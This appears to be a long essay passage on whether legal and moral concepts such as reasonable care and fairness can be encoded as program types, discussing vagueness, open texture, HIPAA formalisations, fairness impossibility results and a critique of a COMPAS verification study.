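Supporters argue that encoding a law improves it. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of ambiguities in Italy's electoral law, traces this idea to a formalisation of the British Nationality Act that revealed hidden imprecisions. It also reports the OECD's case for publishing an official machine-readable version of rules, since everyone who writes software for a law now has to interpret it separately. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers going further and making the algorithm itself the law. It admits that only programmers could then advise people on the law, but questions whether anyone can fully understand technical legal texts now.

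Critics answer that interpretation is part of how law protects people. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) warns that encoding law lets developers build in their own reading of it and may make it harder for individuals to use legal remedies. According to *The Legislative Recipe* (2021), a report from New Zealand concluded that legislation should not be code even where it could be, because the courts might lose their role in interpreting it. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, holds that written text gives law its capacity to protect people and its democratic legitimacy, but it also looks for places where computation could help.

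Australia's "robodebt" system shows what can happen when nobody catches a legal error in time. Witt and colleagues describe how it automatically matched data to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Because of legal errors in the code, the government demanded repayment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people didn't owe, which led to a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

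The critics seem right about authority. In Australia, only a court can settle what a statute means, and only in an actual dispute, so no court can approve an encoding in advance. But the hospital's software has to treat the night doctor in some way, so someone must interpret the statute even if no official encoding is published. A published type with a name attached is easier to challenge than a programmer's private guess. The hospital has more freedom with its own policies, which it can rewrite whenever a type reveals a problem.

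Signing off is also a practical problem. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on formulas for the GDPR, point out that the legal experts needed to validate them are unlikely to know the notation. Witt and colleagues recommend a team with expertise in the relevant area of law, in interpreting statutes and in programming. For Alice's record, each person could sign for what they can judge. The hospital's privacy officer, with advice from doctors and a lawyer, would approve the written rule and a list of decided cases like the table above. A programmer would confirm that the type matches those decisions and passes the checks for contradictions and vacuity. The head of medical records would answer for the error rate of the care list. The model that wrote the translation should not fill any of these roles.

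Their approval should lapse when the law or the policy changes, or when a court interprets the law differently. It should also name someone who can overrule the program, because a doctor on a night shift whom the type wrongly blocks can't wait for a new version to compile.

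## Which moral concepts resist formal statement, and why?

Once a hospital has decided whether the night doctor counts as treating Alice, a programmer can write the answer as a type. "Act with reasonable care" is much harder to write as a type. Suppose Alice has had an operation and a nurse has to check on her during the night. The rule doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly the nurse must do so.

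Philosophers have described four obstacles to answering such questions with a formula: vagueness, open texture, essential contestability and moral particularism. Types handle vagueness fairly well, but the other three much less well.

### Vagueness

A word is vague if it has no sharp boundary. Checking on Alice every 15 minutes is reasonable and checking every eight hours isn't, but no particular minute seems to separate the two. One extra minute surely can't turn reasonable care into neglect. This harmless-looking idea causes trouble as soon as somebody writes it down:

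```
postulate
  often  : Reasonable 15
  slip   : (n : Nat) -> Reasonable n -> Reasonable (n + 1)
  rarely : Not (Reasonable 480)
```

The type `Reasonable n` represents the statement that a gap of `n` minutes between checks is reasonable. Code can reproduce the ancient paradox of the heap by applying `slip` 465 times to `often`, which gives a value of `Reasonable 480`, and then using `rarely` to turn that into a value of `Empty`.

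Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word does have a sharp boundary, but that nobody can know where it is. Even if they are right, a programmer can't put an unknowable number into a type. The practical remedy is to choose one:

```
type Gap = int[m | 0 < m && m <= 30]
```

A checker can enforce a 30-minute limit, and hospitals and legislatures set such limits all the time. But a gap of 31 minutes then breaks the rule, although nobody thinks that one minute matters, and a gap of 30 minutes complies even if Alice is bleeding. The limit is a new norm that serves the old one without defining "reasonable".

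### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the idea of open texture in 1945, distinguished it from vagueness. People apply a vague word like "heap" inconsistently, but even a word like "gold", whose use may be settled, has open texture. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. The existing rules for using the word don't settle whether this substance is gold. He argued that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, because no one can write rules that cover every possible case.

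The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) summarises his best-known example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but toy cars and bicycles fall into a "penumbra of doubt", where judges have to use their discretion. Hart thought lawmakers couldn't avoid such doubt, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and so haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

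Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that doubt about whether a rule applies often comes from the rule's purpose rather than its words. He asked about a park that bans vehicles, where some citizens want to set up a working military truck as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it is unclear whether the rule should keep it out.

Suppose the hospital lists what counts as checking on a patient:

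```
data Check = Visit Nurse Time | Call Nurse Time
```

The ward then installs a camera with software that monitors Alice's breathing. Whoever wrote the norm never considered this, so the norm doesn't settle whether it counts as checking on her. But the type `Check` has no alternative for cameras, so a program that uses it will report that nobody checked on Alice. Adding an alternative is easy once a person notices the problem, but the type checker can't detect that a new question has come up.

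### Contested concepts

W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are *essentially contested*. People use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, but they rank the parts differently. Each side knows that the others use the word differently and still defends its own use. Gallie considered these disputes genuine and reasonable, even though argument can't settle them.

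Courts have given several accounts of reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Someone who omits the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. If an extra check on Alice costs $10 and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 injury, the expected saving is $50, so skipping the check is negligent.

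An English court took a different approach in *Bolam* (1957), holding that a doctor isn't negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that this test doesn't apply to warnings about the risks of treatment. Doctors must now disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant.

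Hand's formula would be a simple refinement type if the three numbers were known. A program could also check whether a recognised guideline permits a practice. A checker can test code against any one of these accounts, but it can't determine which account of care is right. Courts settle which test applies in a given area, so "reasonable care" may not be essentially contested in Gallie's full sense, and fairness is a clearer example of a concept that is.

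### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy doubts that morality depends on principles. He argues that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but in one of Dancy's examples it is no reason because you had stolen the book from a library.

If a patient asks a nurse to let her sleep, that is usually a reason to skip a check. If she asks because internal bleeding has made her confused, the same request is a reason to examine her. A programmer could add an exception for confusion, but on Dancy's view no finite list of exceptions would be complete.

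Dancy accepts that two cases alike in every other respect can't differ morally. So in principle there is a function from all the facts to the right verdict. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that this function must follow a pattern, since people learn to use moral words from a limited number of examples. That is a good reply to the claim that morality has no pattern, but it doesn't help the programmer much, because a type has to be written down and people can recognise many patterns, such as a friend's face, that they can't put into words.

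Particularism is less of a threat to rules that an institution sets, because a rule such as a dose limit can be worth enforcing even if it isn't a true moral principle.

### Counting the judgements in a privacy law

*Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates into formal logic the parts of two US laws that govern the transmission of personal information. HIPAA covers health information and GLBA covers financial information. The paper identifies 84 relevant clauses in HIPAA: 58 that permit a disclosure if some condition holds, 7 that permit one only if a condition holds, and 19 exceptions.

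One clause lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime. The formula for this clause has six conditions. Five concern the sender's role, the recipient's role, the patient's death, the type of data and the purpose of the message. The sixth is the predicate `believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime`, which the logic leaves undefined, so a person has to decide whether it is true.

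DeYoung and colleagues then estimated how much human work each clause would require every time somebody discloses information:

| Work per disclosure | HIPAA clauses | GLBA clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 30 | 4 |
| More, by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |

The clauses that need experts involve beliefs, professional judgement or compliance with other laws. A trained non-expert can answer most questions about purpose, such as whether a message is sent to prevent fraud.

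Even the clauses in the top row depend on human judgement, but people make that judgement in advance. For example, HIPAA allows hospitals to disclose directory information for directory purposes. If a hospital limits its information desk staff to seeing directory information and answering directory requests, nobody has to assess the purpose of each reply. Types can often encode a judgement in the same way, once somebody has made it for a whole class of cases.

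*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) counts individual conditions instead, and divides them into objective ones, which a program can decide, and subjective ones, which need a person. Its algorithm checks a policy against a log of past actions and returns a shorter policy that contains only what it couldn't decide. One example is a duty to answer a patient's request for information at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. The log shows whether the answer came within 30 days, but a person has to judge whether an earlier one was feasible.

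*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) estimates that its algorithm can decide every condition in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses, at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, and less than 80% in the remaining 43. It also reports that an implementation ran fast enough for practical use on simulated logs.

These figures are the designers' own estimates, and they count clauses rather than disclosures. A hospital may send thousands of messages under one clause and none under another. The figures also cover the more tractable part of the law, because DeYoung and colleagues left out sections with abstract demands, such as GLBA's requirement to develop standards for keeping customer records secure. They would probably have left out a duty of reasonable care too.

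### Fairness has too many definitions

With fairness, the difficulty is a surplus of formal definitions. Suppose a court uses software that labels defendants as high or low risk. There are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. Two demands both sound like fairness:

- **Equal error rates**: people who won't reoffend are equally likely to get the label "high" in both groups, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to get the label "low".
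- **Calibration**: the label means the same in both groups, so the same share of the people with the label "high" go on to reoffend.

Now suppose that the software correctly labels 80% of future reoffenders as high risk in each group, and that 80% of the people it labels as high risk reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with the label "high" | 400 | 160 |
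| Everyone with the label "high" | 500 | 200 |
| People with the label "high" who don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| All people who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these with the label "high" | 20% | 5% |

The label is calibrated, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high risk in group A as in group B. To raise group B's rate to 20%, the same as group A's, the software would have to label 160 people in group B who won't reoffend as high risk. The label would then cover 320 people in group B, of whom 160 reoffend, so "high risk" would mean a 50% chance of reoffending in group B but an 80% chance in group A.

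Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of people with the label "high" who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the software misses, then:

```
false positive rate  =  p/(1 - p)  ·  (1 - v)/v  ·  (1 - m)
```

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups and *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the software never wrongly predicts that someone will reoffend or never identifies a reoffender.

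Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for software that gives each person a probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, those in each group add up to the number of people who reoffend. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who don't, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. Then:

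```
500x + 500y = 500        so  x +  y = 1
200x + 800y = 200        so  x + 4y = 1
```

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which means perfect prediction. So if the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect software can satisfy a type that requires both calibration and equal averages.

A model could find this proof, but the proof doesn't show which demand to give up. A judge who relies on the label has good reason to want calibration, while a defendant who won't reoffend has good reason to care about false accusations. This was roughly the dispute over COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants who didn't reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally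 well for both groups.

### Can a solver show that COMPAS is unethical?

Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, claim to verify the ethics of COMPAS with a logic that combines obligation and permission with "always" and "eventually". They define a system as fair if it doesn't consider sensitive attributes such as race. This definition differs from both calibration and equality of error rates, and software can satisfy it while using postcodes that correlate closely with race. They acknowledge that definitions of fairness conflict and say they formalise only some of them.

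Their axioms have a more serious problem. According to one, any system with an add-on tool that explains its decisions is ethical. According to another, an ethical system is always fair. Together they imply that any system with such a tool will always be fair. A third axiom makes a biased system unethical, so a biased system with the tool would be both ethical and unethical.

They then use the solver Z3 to test five properties on a set of COMPAS data. The properties sound sensible, but the data behind them don't match the words:

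| Property in words | Data that stand in for it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| The system may assess people with prior offences | "Assesses" means that the person reoffended | Satisfied |
| It must assess people without using sensitive attributes | "Uses sensitive attributes" means that the person is African-American | Not satisfied |
| It must not label people as reoffenders because of race | "Labels" means a score of at least 5 out of 10 | Not satisfied |
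| It must not label people who have no prior offences | The same score, and the number of prior offences | Not satisfied |
| People with the label can eventually appeal | "Can appeal" means that the person's score category is "High" | Satisfied |

With these substitutions, the second property requires everyone who isn't African-American to reoffend, so even a perfectly fair system would fail it. The last property passes without any information about appeals.

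The third property forbids the conditional "if this person is African-American, the system labels them as a reoffender". That conditional is true of every white defendant, whatever their score, because its "if" part is false. Any data set that includes a white person therefore violates the property as literally written.

The printed algorithm doesn't explain the results either. It declares "obligatory" as a function without any axioms, so Z3 may treat everything as obligatory. The second property should then pass on any data, but Priya and Rao report that it fails.

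A real test of whether COMPAS uses race would compare two runs that differ only in the defendant's race, just as noninterference compares runs that differ only in secret inputs. But a record of past decisions contains only one run per person. Priya and Rao say they check recorded outcomes, not the model, and that their results aren't claims about the deployed system. They are right to be cautious, because the study gives no evidence about whether COMPAS is fair.

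### A slot for human judgement

Defenders of types can reply that a type needn't define a difficult concept. It can simply require a person's judgement:

```
tellPolice : (p : Patient) -> Died p -> Suspicion p -> Unit

data CareReview : Shift -> Type where
  signed : (s : Shift) -> SeniorNurse -> Reason -> CareReview s
```

If generated code can't call the constructors, only a person can supply these values. This works very well for `Suspicion`. HIPAA's test is whether the hospital suspects a crime, not whether there was one, so an honest signed statement is almost exactly what the law requires.

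By contrast, a value of type `CareReview` shows that a senior nurse judged the care to be reasonable. She may be mistaken, so the type can have a value even when the care was unreasonable. The slot marks where the programmer left the concept out. It is still useful because the program can't proceed without a judgement, and an auditor can see who made it. But if a ward has to fill dozens of slots every night, the staff will probably start signing without thinking.

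Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" resist formalisation because lawmakers want room for context and changing social norms. Wiles would formalise only the law that can and should be executable. On this view, a type that leaves a slot for judgement is often the right design.

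### Degrees instead of yes or no

Another reply is to treat vague concepts as matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* applies this to a care robot that shouldn't open the curtains while its user is undressed. The user gives each kind of clothing a number from 0 to 1, such as 1 for a dress, 0.8 for sleepwear, 0.5 for trousers and 0.4 for a T-shirt. The robot combines the numbers for what she is wearing and treats her as dressed if the total reaches 0.8, so one sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) aren't enough.

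The robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed, so the threshold turns the degree back into a yes or no. If the user raised the threshold to 0.81, a nightgown would no longer be enough. This cutoff is as sharp as the nurse's 30-minute limit, but it is acceptable here because the user may decide how much she wants to wear before the neighbours can see in.

The same robot makes an exception if the user is "highly distressed", which it estimates from her age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. But a high heart rate may come from fear or from climbing the stairs, so the robot can't tell whether she is distressed just by checking it against a threshold.

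Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, treat norms as constraints that an action either meets or breaks, and values as objectives that an action promotes to some degree. The nurse might treat the dose limit as a constraint, and weigh Alice's safety against Alice's sleep and dignity. A threshold can turn this weighing into a constraint, but Sileno and Zurek note that doing so loses information and that hard constraints may rule out valuable actions. They say people need to use judgement again in hard cases. Degrees therefore represent vagueness and trade-offs better than a yes or no, but they don't help with a camera that nobody foresaw or with a dispute about what care is.

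### Checking the structure of an argument

Heydari and Leowald accept that no program can settle open-textured questions, but propose checking how people argue about them. In their design, a language model translates law into a typed language based on Catala, and a small program called a kernel checks the translation. For deadlines and taxes, the kernel certifies that the result follows from the formalised rules. For questions of judgement, it certifies only that the argument has the right structure.

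One of their examples is whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on trade between states. They use a five-part test:

- Is the activity economic?
- Does the law require a link to movement between states?
- Did Congress make findings about the effect on trade?
- Is the causal connection too weak?
- Does the law enter an area traditionally left to the states?

Each answer must be "supports", "opposes" or "neutral", with a written reason. The kernel rejects an analysis that skips a question or contains inconsistent answers. A hospital could similarly require a nurse to record her view of Alice's breathing, pain, wound and wishes before closing a check.

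This formalises a duty to consider certain things, which some laws impose directly, but not the conclusion to draw from them. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that whether an activity is economic "depends on a judgment that no formal system can supply". But in their design a language model supplies that judgement, so the slot doesn't even guarantee that a person has thought about the question. They haven't yet compared the design with other legal AI systems.

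The structure can also contain disputed law. The kernel treats a case as lost if the activity is non-economic, whatever the other answers are. It also treats an answer of "supports" to the second question as an error, because the analysis should then have ended earlier. Both rules are interpretations of court decisions, and lawyers could disagree with them. Dancy's objection applies too, though less strongly than it might seem, because a factor can support regulation in one case and oppose it in another, as he would expect. But the list of factors is fixed, so a nurse would need an extra field for anything the form's designers didn't think of.

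### Letting precedents extend the type

Heydari and Leowald also argue that open texture shrinks as courts decide cases. They draw on the philosopher John Horty, who treats a precedent as a ranking of reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle, because its dangerous speed outweighs the fact that people ride it for fun. This ruling has consequences for later cases:

| New case | Relevant reasons | What the precedent implies |
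|---|---|---|
| Motorised scooter | Dangerous speed, recreation | The court must count it as a vehicle |
| Child's tricycle | Recreation only | The court must not count it as a vehicle |
| Ambulance | Emergency use, which no court has weighed | The court may decide either way |

A library could add a constructor for each ruling and send undecided cases to a person. Of the four replies, this one comes closest to formalising the concept, because each ruling adds more of the concept's content to the type. But somebody still has to decide which reasons are present, for example whether a scooter that can't go faster than a jogger has a "dangerous speed".

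Courts also overturn earlier rulings. Heydari and Leowald mention an American appeals court that held that a dredge wasn't a "vessel", because an earlier ruling about a similar platform seemed to settle the matter. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2005. A type based on the earlier ruling would have been wrong, and adding a constructor wouldn't have corrected it. New inventions can create doubts faster than courts resolve them.

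English law limits this approach further for reasonable care. In *Qualcast v Haynes* (1959), a foundry worker had burned his foot with molten metal, and the trial judge felt bound by earlier cases about protective clothing. The House of Lords held that a finding about which precautions were reasonable in one case doesn't bind later courts. A library of past rulings on night-time checks could still help a nurse or a judge, but a program that accepted one of them as proof of reasonable care would give it more authority than English law does.
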